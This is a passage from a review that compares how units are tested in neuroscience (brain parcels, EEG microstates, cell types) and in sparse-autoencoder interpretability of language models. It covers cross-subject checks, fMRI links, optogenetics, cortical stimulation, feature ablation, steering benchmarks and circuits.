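Testing the units on new people is a better check. Glasser and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the combination of properties typical of each area in their brain map, then ran it on people whose scans they hadn't used to make the map. It detected 96.6% of the areas, including some in unusual positions. This shows that nearly every area has a recognisable profile that recurs across people. But the classifier used the same kinds of scan as the map, and it could also recognise an area that was only a section of a gradual change in these properties, so a high detection rate doesn't prove that the borders are sharp.

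Zhi and colleagues ran a more demanding test, using their distance-controlled coefficient to measure how well published maps predicted borders in people's brain activity across many tasks. Maps that follow the folds of the brain did no better than chance. Maps from resting scans did well, sometimes as well as a map made from the task data, so connectivity at rest predicts where activity changes during tasks. Maps that combine functional and anatomical criteria did substantially worse than purely functional ones.

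That result counts against using a multimodal map as a guide to function, but not necessarily against its anatomical borders. A border in myelin could separate two pieces of tissue that behave alike in every task the researchers tried. Also, resting and task scans both measure blood oxygen, so they share errors that don't affect a myelin map, such as those from large veins.

### Scalp maps and fMRI networks

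Microstate researchers have looked for independent evidence in fMRI, which locates brain activity far better than EEG but tracks it much more slowly. In 2010, Juliane Britz, Dimitri Van De Ville and Christoph Michel recorded both at once. They made a time series of when each microstate was present, smoothed it to imitate the slow response of blood flow, and looked for brain areas whose fMRI signal rose and fell with it. Map A correlated with activity in areas for sound and language, B with visual areas, C with a network that includes the anterior cingulate and the insula, and D with areas involved in attention.

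The smoothing removes most of the rapid switching that defines microstates. A five-second window holds about 50 states of 100 milliseconds each. If four equally common maps occurred in random order, each map's share of the window would typically vary by about 6 percentage points around 25%, and only this slow variation can appear in the fMRI. A correlation could show that map B is more common when the visual cortex is more or less active, but not whether the brain switches abruptly into state B.

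The links also vary between studies. Han Yuan and colleagues (2012) used independent component analysis, found 13 microstates, and reported that some fMRI networks corresponded to a combination of several. Anna Custo and colleagues (2017) used seven maps and estimated the sources of each from the EEG. Their sources for A, B and D broadly fit the earlier links, but they traced map C to the precuneus and posterior cingulate, which belong to the default mode network. They traced another map to areas like those that Britz and colleagues had linked to C. Splitting one map into two could explain the change. If so, the fMRI link for C depended on the number of maps.

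Patricia Milz and colleagues (2016) added to the doubts by finding that map A became more common when people pictured things and map B when they thought in words. The opposite would be expected if A reflected language areas and B visual ones. A map can become more common without its network working harder, since strong EEG rhythms often accompany idle cortex, but a link between maps and networks that can explain either result is hard to test.

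Any such correlation can support microstates only if two confounds are ruled out. The first is the strength of the 10 Hz rhythm, which varies over seconds, affects the microstate labels and correlates with fMRI signals, especially in visual areas. An analyst should therefore check whether the microstates predict the fMRI signal better than the strength of the rhythm does. The second is movement, which disturbs the EEG and fMRI recordings at the same time. For example, a link between an fMRI network and the vertical map that Jordánek and colleagues found in salt water could come entirely from movement.

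### Outside evidence for a feature

An SAE researcher can already see every activation in the network, so it is less obvious what an outside measurement would be. The network's weights are one candidate, since an SAE usually learns only from activations. In a one-layer model of the kind Bricken and colleagues studied, an analyst can calculate how much feature i directly raises the score of each possible next token t:

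sₜ = dᵢ · uₜ

Here dᵢ is the feature's direction and uₜ is the list of output weights for the token. One of Bricken and colleagues' features is active on Arabic script, and the tokens it favours are mostly pieces of Arabic script. If such tokens made up 1% of the vocabulary, a random direction's top 20 would include 0.2 of them on average, so even a handful would be notable. In deeper models, later layers can change the effect, but the calculation covers only the direct path to the output.

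The weights are better evidence for the feature's direction than for its borders, just as temperature was better evidence for the line than for its division into quarters. Arabic text usually continues in Arabic, so nearly any direction that distinguishes it from other text will favour Arabic tokens. If an SAE split the script into two arbitrary features, both would probably have convincing lists of favoured tokens.

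A second possible check is to compare units with concepts that people have labelled for other purposes. Elana Simon and James Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a protein language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from words. They compared the features with a database in which biologists had annotated binding sites, structural motifs and other parts of proteins. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched annotated concepts, covering up to 143 concepts, compared with at most 46 neurons and 15 concepts.

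They also trained an SAE on a version of the model with random weights, the same control that Heap and colleagues used for text. Its features matched individual amino acids but not more complex concepts. These annotations could therefore separate the trained network from the random one, which the labels on text features could not do. This is probably because a binding site can't be identified from any one amino acid. But many features matched the same concept, so the annotations don't show which of them, if any, is the right unit.

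Searching a large dictionary for a feature that matches a labelled concept also produces chance matches. With 100 examples, half of which contain the concept, the best of 16,384 randomly active features would classify about 70% of the examples correctly. With 10,000 examples, it would classify about 52% correctly. The analyst should therefore choose the feature on one set of examples and report its score on another.

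### Features shared between models

A third check is to look for the same features in other models. If two separately trained models both have a feature for Arabic script, the feature can't be an accident of one training run. This tests more than retraining an SAE with a different seed, which uses the same activations. Decoder directions can't be compared directly across models because each model has its own coordinates, so researchers first match features by whether they are active on the same text.

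Bricken and colleagues found the Arabic feature in two one-layer models trained from different seeds, and its activations in the two models had a correlation above 0.9. Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer with Mamba, which processes text quite differently, and found similar counterparts for most features. They also compared two SAEs trained on the same model, and SAEs from two transformers with different seeds. These comparisons indicate the highest match rate to expect between different designs. If only 70% of features match when the model stays the same, a rate of 60% between two models means that changing the model reduced the match rate only slightly.

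Peng and colleagues' largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries matched much less well, at about 8%. But large dictionaries differ a good deal even when only the random seed changes, so this doesn't show that the other 92% of features are specific to one model.

Such figures need a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters. A 2024 study led by Wes Gurnee compared single neurons across five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds. For each neuron, the researchers found the best match in another model, then the best match after mixing that model's neurons together with a random rotation. They counted a neuron as universal only if it matched the real neurons much better than the mixtures, and between 1% and 5% of neurons passed. The rotation keeps all the information in the other model, so the comparison tests whether the individual neurons are special.

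Michael Lan and colleagues (2024) paired SAE features from two language models by their activations, then checked whether features that point in similar directions in one model have partners that do so in the other. The similarity between the two models' feature geometries was well above a baseline of randomly shuffled pairs, particularly in the middle layers.

Matched features can easily score higher than shuffled pairs when only their activations are compared. Even two untrained networks could share a "bridge" feature that is active on exactly the same text. A match in geometry is more convincing, because an untrained network gives each word a random pattern, so "bridge" would be no closer to "tunnel" than to "Tuesday". The best control would be to run the whole comparison on pairs of untrained networks as well and report how much training improves the match.

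Even then, two models may share a feature because they learned from similar text. A shared feature is unlikely to be an accident of training, but it could still come from the sparsity penalty, which was the same for both SAEs. If the penalty splits Arabic script in one model, it may split it the same way in the other.

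## Intervening on a unit

A unit can recur in every run, have clear borders and match outside measurements without affecting what the system does next. To find out whether a brain or network uses a unit, researchers have to change it and see what happens.

### What an intervention has to show

Suppose a researcher thinks a feature represents bridges, and increases its activation while a language model writes about holidays. The result supports the claim if it meets four conditions:

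1. The text changes.
2. It changes in the way the researcher predicted, with more mentions of bridges.
3. Little else changes, so the model still writes fluently and answers the question.
4. An equally strong push in another direction produces fewer mentions of bridges.

The fourth condition matters because any large disturbance changes the output of a complex system. For a brain parcel, the matched alternative is a neighbouring patch of cortex that receives the same current. For a cell type, it is an equal number of other cells from the same place.

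Even a specific effect can give the wrong idea of what a unit does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. For example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, which makes the region look more essential than it is.

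An intervention can also make a unit look less important than it is, because other parts of the system compensate. In a language model, later components partly make up for earlier ones that have been removed. In mice, each half of the brain has an area that keeps a planned movement ready. When researchers briefly silenced this area on one side, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Silencing only one side could have hidden how much the plan depends on these areas.

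### Why an effect does not single out a unit

A small push of size s along a direction d changes an output by about

s (g · d)

where d has length 1 and g points the way the output rises fastest. Suppose two features lie 60 degrees apart and g lies halfway between them. A push along either feature has 87% of the largest possible effect, since the cosine of 30 degrees is 0.87. A researcher whose SAE contains the first feature will find that it works, and so will a researcher whose SAE contains the second. Neither has shown that the network uses that direction as a unit.

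Side effects can help distinguish the candidates. Suppose a second output depends on the direction at right angles to g in the same plane. Pushing along one feature lowers that output by half the size of the push, and pushing along the other raises it by half. Only a push along g leaves it unchanged. But g is the best direction for the first output, and a third output may have a different one, so this procedure need not lead to one unit that serves every purpose.

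*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found this kind of overlap in practice. The researchers found a direction for a behaviour by training a classifier to recognise it from the activations. SAE features close to that direction changed the model's behaviour about equally well.

The same problem affects cell types and brain parcels. If half of the cells in a cluster drive a behaviour, stimulating the whole cluster will produce it, and so will stimulating a larger cluster that contains the first. The experimenter has to stimulate the parts separately to find out which grouping matters.

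### Switching cells on and off

Biologists can do this with optogenetics. They make the cells that express a chosen gene produce a light-sensitive protein, then use light to activate or silence those cells.

One of the clearest results comes from the arcuate nucleus, a small structure at the base of the brain that helps to control hunger. In 2011, Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to stimulate its neurons that express the gene *Agrp*, and well-fed mice began to eat within minutes. They ate more when the light reached more of these neurons or flashed faster. Stimulating *Pomc*-expressing neurons in the same nucleus made mice eat less, though this effect took longer. Heat from the light or general disturbance of the nucleus can't easily explain opposite effects from neighbouring cells.

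Jessica Cardin and colleagues (2009) found a similar contrast in the mouse cortex. They drove two classes of neuron at frequencies from 8 to 200 Hz, using each class as the matched alternative for the other. Driving fast-firing inhibitory neurons, most of which belong to the *Pvalb* family, selectively strengthened gamma rhythms (roughly 30–80 Hz), while driving excitatory neurons strengthened only slower rhythms.

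Biologists knew all these classes before anyone clustered transcriptomes, so the experiments support divisions that clustering recovered rather than discovered. Clustering also divides *Agrp*, *Pomc* and *Pvalb* neurons further, and stimulating a whole class does not test those finer divisions.

Some experiments have intervened on subtypes within a family. Sherry Jingjing Wu and colleagues (2023) used combinations of genes to label subtypes of the *Sst* family and mapped the connections of three of them. The subtypes connected with different classes of excitatory neuron. When two contacted the same class, they did so on different parts of its branches. This is good causal evidence that the *Sst* family contains more than one unit, because activating one group of neurons and recording from another shows an effect, not just a correlation. But the experiments tested connections, not behaviour,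 and a genetic label can include several neighbouring clusters.

Interventions have therefore tested families of neurons well, and have tested some subtypes within them. Most of the 5,322 clusters in the mouse atlas are much finer, and researchers have no genetic tool that labels each one alone. Where types merge gradually, even such a tool would not be enough to show that they are distinct, because the effect of stimulation would also have to change more across a border than within a type.

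### Stimulating the cortex

For brain parcels, the ideal experiment would use a row of electrodes that crosses a border. The effect of stimulation should change abruptly at the border and little on either side of it.

Surgeons sometimes come close to intervening on a unit when they place electrodes in people with epilepsy. Josef Parvizi and colleagues (2012) stimulated two sites, about a centimetre apart, that responded selectively to faces. The patient saw the face of the person in front of him distort, which did not happen when they stimulated nearby sites. The experiment supports a functional border, but researchers had found the face areas by comparing responses to faces with responses to other images, not by using an unsupervised method.

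Starting in the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated patients' motor cortex and recorded which part of the body moved. His results led to the textbook picture of a continuous body map running from the feet to the face. *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues, 2023) revised this map, beginning with connectivity data. It reported three regions that interrupt the map, between or beside the areas for the foot, hand and mouth.

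These regions connect strongly with one another and with a network that helps to control actions. In all seven intensively scanned adults, they connected to that network more strongly than the foot, hand or mouth areas did. The cortex in these regions was also thinner. The regions were more active when people prepared to move a hand or foot than during the movement itself, a difference the neighbouring areas did not show. Gordon and colleagues propose that the three regions help to plan whole-body movements.

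This predicts that stimulating them will not produce the isolated movements that stimulating the neighbouring areas does. Gordon and colleagues mapped stimulation sites from an earlier study onto the cortex and found a region where stimulation had never produced movement in anyone. That region matched the middle one of their three.

The match is encouraging, but the researchers looked for it after they had drawn the new map, and it covers only one of the three regions. Silence is also weak evidence, because Penfield's stimulation produced movement at only about half of the sites he tried. Five sites chosen in advance would all be silent about 3% of the time by chance, and the chance of finding five silent neighbours somewhere along the motor cortex is higher. It would be better evidence if stimulating these sites produced whole-body actions. Longer stimulation does produce such actions in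 macaques, including climbing and defensive postures, and Gordon and colleagues suggest that the macaque sites may correspond to the new regions in humans.

In a later clinical trial, Jianxun Ren and colleagues (2026) targeted either the network or adjacent areas with magnetic stimulation in people with Parkinson's disease. After two weeks, 56% of the 18 patients in the network group had responded, compared with 22% of the 18 in the adjacent group. The comparison is close to the right control because both groups received the same kind of stimulation. With so few patients, the difference could still be due to chance, and a benefit for patients does not show exactly where the network's borders lie.

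Other clinical evidence is less direct. *A generalized epilepsy network derived from brain abnormalities and deep brain stimulation* found that the epilepsy network aligned more closely with the three new regions than with the leg, hand and mouth areas. According to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, the connections of the main surgical targets for Parkinson's disease place them in the same network. In both cases, researchers inferred the network's involvement from connectivity and did not stimulate the motor cortex on either side of a border.

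### Attempts to change a microstate

A microstate is harder to manipulate because researchers can't switch on a scalp map directly. They can only change the brain and see how the maps respond. The shares of time spent in each state add up to 100%, so more time in one state means less in the others. An intervention that acts on map D alone should not change the shapes of the other maps or the proportion of the remaining time spent in each.

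Laura Diaz Hernandez and colleagues (2016) gave 20 healthy people 20 sessions each of neurofeedback, in which a sound signalled when map D was present and the participants tried to produce more of it. Across the sessions, the time they spent in D rose by about 1.9 percentage points while they were trying and 0.4 points at rest.

People can therefore learn to change a microstate statistic, but they may not be controlling a separate state. D was less common when the alpha rhythm, at around 10 Hz, was stronger, so the participants might have learned to weaken alpha instead. One control would be to train a second group to reduce alpha and a third to produce map B. If D increased only in the group trained on it, general relaxation or a change in alpha could not explain the result.

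Pierpaolo Croce, Filippo Zappasodi and Paolo Capotosto (2018) came closer to changing one microstate alone. They used magnetic stimulation to temporarily inhibit five parietal sites in 16 people, and also gave them sham stimulation. After they stimulated sites in the attention and default mode networks, map C changed shape but maps A, B and D did not. Sham stimulation and stimulation of a lower site changed none of the maps.

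This is the strongest of these results because it has a sham condition and a comparison site. It shows that map C depends on something the other maps do not, but it does not show that the brain switches into and out of a state C. Stimulation could change the map's shape by changing the balance between two sources that contribute to C, even if those sources varied continuously.

Drugs have broader effects. Fiorenzo Artoni and colleagues (2022) gave 23 surgical patients increasing doses of propofol, an anaesthetic. Light sedation made the sequence of microstates more complex, while deeper anaesthesia made the sequence simpler and the microstates longer. Propofol also greatly changes the rhythms of the EEG. A linear process with those new rhythms could show similar changes in duration, so the result does not establish that the drug acts on states.

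Animals would allow more precise experiments. Piorecka, Vejmola and colleagues (2025), in *Microstate in rats' EEG*, implanted electrodes on the surface of the cortex in 30 rats and found five maps that explained 71% of the variance. States lasted 0.26 seconds on average, considerably longer than in people. The recordings came from a drug study, but the researchers analysed only the ten minutes before the rats received a drug. They suggest optogenetics and deep-brain stimulation as next steps.

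An experiment could silence the neurons that seem to produce one microstate map and check whether only that map disappears. It could also test for switching by delivering the same brief stimulus during different microstates, at moments matched for field strength and phase of the main rhythm. If the response changed abruptly with the microstate, the label would carry information that the continuous signal did not.

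### Removing and amplifying features

Interventions on SAE features are much easier, because a researcher can edit a network's activations directly and run it again on the same text. Ablation removes the feature's contribution:

x′ = x − fᵢ dᵢ

Steering sets its activation to a chosen value α:

x′ = x + (α − fᵢ) dᵢ

As before, x is the activation vector, fᵢ the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction. The edit leaves the rest of x unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. It therefore tests one direction and when to apply it, not the rest of the dictionary.

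Ablating a feature shows what it contributes at its ordinary strength. On average, ablating features that recur across seeds affects GPT-2's predictions more than ablating those that don't. Steering often uses activations much higher than usual, so it shows only how the model can respond to that direction.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the comparison in which prompting and further training beat SAEs at steering. It took its concepts from the labels of SAE features and steered two Gemma 2 models while they answered ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a 0 on any of them makes the score 0, so an answer that only repeats "bridge" fails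 because it doesn't follow the instruction.

Averaged over four layers, prompting scored 0.89 and SAEs scored 0.17. Difference-in-means is the fairest comparison for an SAE feature because it also steers along one direction, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It scored 0.24 and did better than the SAE on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept did not improve steering, so a feature's reliability as a detector is weak evidence of its effect.

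Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that Wu and colleagues chose the wrong features. They distinguish input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely. When they strongly amplified an early-layer feature that was active on the word "primary", the model repeated "school", as though "primary" had just appeared in the text. Amplifying a later-layer feature that made "hair" more likely produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

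To find output features, Arad and colleagues list the 20 words that a feature's direction most promotes, according to the network's output weights. They then amplify the feature after the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how probable the highest-ranked of these words becomes. The table shows how features with a high output score performed on Wu and colleagues' benchmark. LoRA is a form of further training that needs little compute.

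| Method, on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues tested it | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, high output score | 0.55 | 0.47 |

Selection clearly helped, and in a separate test, random subsets of features of the same size brought no significant gain. But the SAE scores had already risen before selection, and at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over Wu and colleagues' result came from other differences between the experiments. Selection also discards concepts, since even a low threshold removed about 60% of the features in Arad and colleagues' main analysis. The high scores therefore show that some features steer well, but they don't show that an SAE can steer a model towards any concept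 a user names.

Better labels may matter as much as selection by effect. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features with tags, such as "baseball", that people give their posts on question-and-answer forums. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the features then steered about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' tests, but not as well as prompting. Also filtering the features by output score helped only modestly.

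Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that features chosen mainly for matching a topic also had the expected effect on the text. This is stronger evidence for a feature than if it had been chosen for that effect. However, they chose topics for which the SAE had a good feature, whereas LoRA's score came from a different list of concepts. A fair test would use LoRA and difference-in-means on the topics used for the SAE.

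The link between meaning and effect is weaker across whole SAEs. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs and tested whether those with features that a language model could label better also steered better. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that the SAE with better labels also steered better in roughly 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word improved steering by 53% over selection by output score, but the association with labels disappeared. This criterion measures how much a feature changes the output, not whether the change fits the feature's label.

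A feature that fails to steer may also need stronger steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded features that had little effect on the output. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the remaining features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond sufficiently at any strength in the tested range. But stronger steering also does more damage. Wu and colleagues found that every method made the model follow instructions less well as the strength increased. Researchers should therefore report the effect and the damage at several strengths, and compare methods at equal damage. They also need a partly random SAE as a control, since such SAEs sometimes matched normal ones on causal editing.

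### Feature circuits

A feature circuit describes how several features work together to produce a behaviour. Testing every feature by ablation would take too long, so researchers estimate each effect from a slope:

effect of feature i ≈ (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) × ∂m/∂fᵢ

Here m measures the behaviour, for example as the score of one answer minus the score of another, and fᵢ′ is the feature's activation on a contrasting text, or zero. They keep the features with the largest estimated effects and estimate the links between them in a similar way. They then check the resulting circuit by ablating everything outside it.

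The estimate can miss a feature that has a backup. Suppose an output is 1 if either of two features is active and 0 otherwise. When both are active, a small change in either leaves the output at 1, so both slopes are zero. Ablating only one feature also has no effect, but ablating both changes the output to 0.

Samuel Marks and colleagues (2024) used feature circuits to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so it relied heavily on gender. A person inspected the features in its circuit and removed those that seemed to concern gender. On biographies where gender did not predict profession, this raised accuracy from about 62% to 88%, while removing randomly chosen features made no difference.

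This experiment meets all four conditions better than most steering results. The researchers predicted the effect from the features' meanings, the classifier's accuracy on gender fell close to chance, and its accuracy on professions improved. The result is evidence for the removed features as a group, but not for each feature individually, because another dictionary that divided the same information differently might have worked just as well.

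### The fat giraffe

Even a successful intervention may act on a category that the network never uses. In what interpretability researchers call the "fat giraffe" argument, a hypothetical network draws any animal a user names. Its early layers turn the request into about fifty measurements, such as size, furriness and tail length. The later layers draw the animal from these measurements alone, without using the category "giraffe".

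An SAE trained on the later layers could still return a feature for giraffes. Each request names one animal, so a dictionary of animals needs only one active feature at a time, whereas a dictionary of measurements needs all of its features active at once. A larger dictionary might add a feature for fat giraffes. The network computes with the measurements, even though the requests do fall into these categories.

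Steering would not expose the mistake. Suppose a giraffe has a size of 5 and a furriness of 1, and a bear has a size of 2 and a furriness of 4. Adding 3 to the bear's size and subtracting 3 from its furriness turns it into a giraffe. The researcher would see the predicted effect because the giraffe direction changes the right measurements.

A better test is to set a combination that no familiar animal has, such as a size of 5 and a furriness of 4. If the later layers use measurements, they will draw a large, furry animal. If they use stored categories, they should draw something more like a giraffe or a bear. The researcher can also change size alone and check whether it has the same effect on every animal.

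Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model can do many tasks but does only a few on any one text, so its activations may be sparse across tasks even if the measurements within one task are not. The size of the dictionary also limits how many categories an SAE can list. With 1,000 tasks that each use 50 measurements, an SAE could represent all the measurements with 50,000 features, while listing 1,000 categories for each task would take a million features. This second argument is weaker for very large dictionaries, which have room for the categories.

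Categories can still be useful even if the network does not compute with them. If a model behaves similarly on all examples within a category, an auditor can test a few examples from each category instead of every possible input. But the auditor should not expect the categories to predict how the model will behave on a new combination. The fat giraffe argument also does not show how often real SAEs make this mistake. In a related case, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues studied number comparison in a real language model and found that the model relied mainly on one direction, although its representations of numbers were curved.

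### Which conclusions causal evidence supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they need, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

- If activations in a layer predict refusal, a researcher can conclude that the layer contains information about it, but not that the model uses that information there.
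- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal under the tested conditions. They may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not extend to new kinds of request.
- If a model complied with one particular harmful request, the researcher can ask what change would have made it refuse. The answer applies to that request, and extending it to others requires a model of how the mechanism works.

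Joshi and colleagues argue that training an SAE gives only the first kind of evidence. It finds a sparse description of the activations, but not a unique set of concepts. Ablating a circuit gives the second kind, but does not show that the behaviour arises only in that circuit.

They consider most claims of the third kind hard to verify. This seems too pessimistic for a specified edit, since a researcher can rerun a network on the same request and change only that edit, which nobody can do with a brain. It is harder to know whether the edit changed only refusal. For example, if every positive text in the data is about films and every negative one is about politics, a researcher cannot use the data to distinguish a direction for sentiment from one for topic. The researcher needs texts in which one varies without the other.

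An effect could be more stable than the features that produce it. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report such a case in small networks that solve equations from physics, such as the heat equation. They trained three networks for each of six equations and three SAEs on each network. Features from different SAEs on the same network matched poorly, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.35. By comparison, a random direction in this 128-dimensional space would have an average similarity of about 0.27 to its closest match among 512 others.

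They then removed features that tracked physical quantities and measured the smallest share of space and time containing 80% of the resulting change. They report that this share varied little between networks for four of the six equations, and conclude that the location of the effect is a property of the network, not of a particular SAE.

The evidence does not support that conclusion. The share measures how concentrated an effect is, not where it occurs, and the researchers compared it across separately trained networks, not across SAEs of the same network. They also edited the last layer before the output, where removing feature i changes the output by

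Δu = fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

with w the output weights. For a network with a single output, w · dᵢ is one fixed number, so the map of the effect is just the map of the feature's activation on a different scale. Sparse features are active in few places, so their effects will be concentrated whether or not they represent anything physical. By the definition that Patil and colleagues give, the chosen features even had less concentrated effects than matched controls on four of the six equations, although they describe the same numbers as an advantage.

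A better test would be to train several SAEs on one network, remove from each SAE every feature related to the same concept, and compare how the network's output changes. If the changes matched even though the features differed, the group of features would be a better candidate for a real unit than any single feature in it. The test could start with Gerasimov and colleagues' subspaces, which recurred across seeds although their individual features did not.
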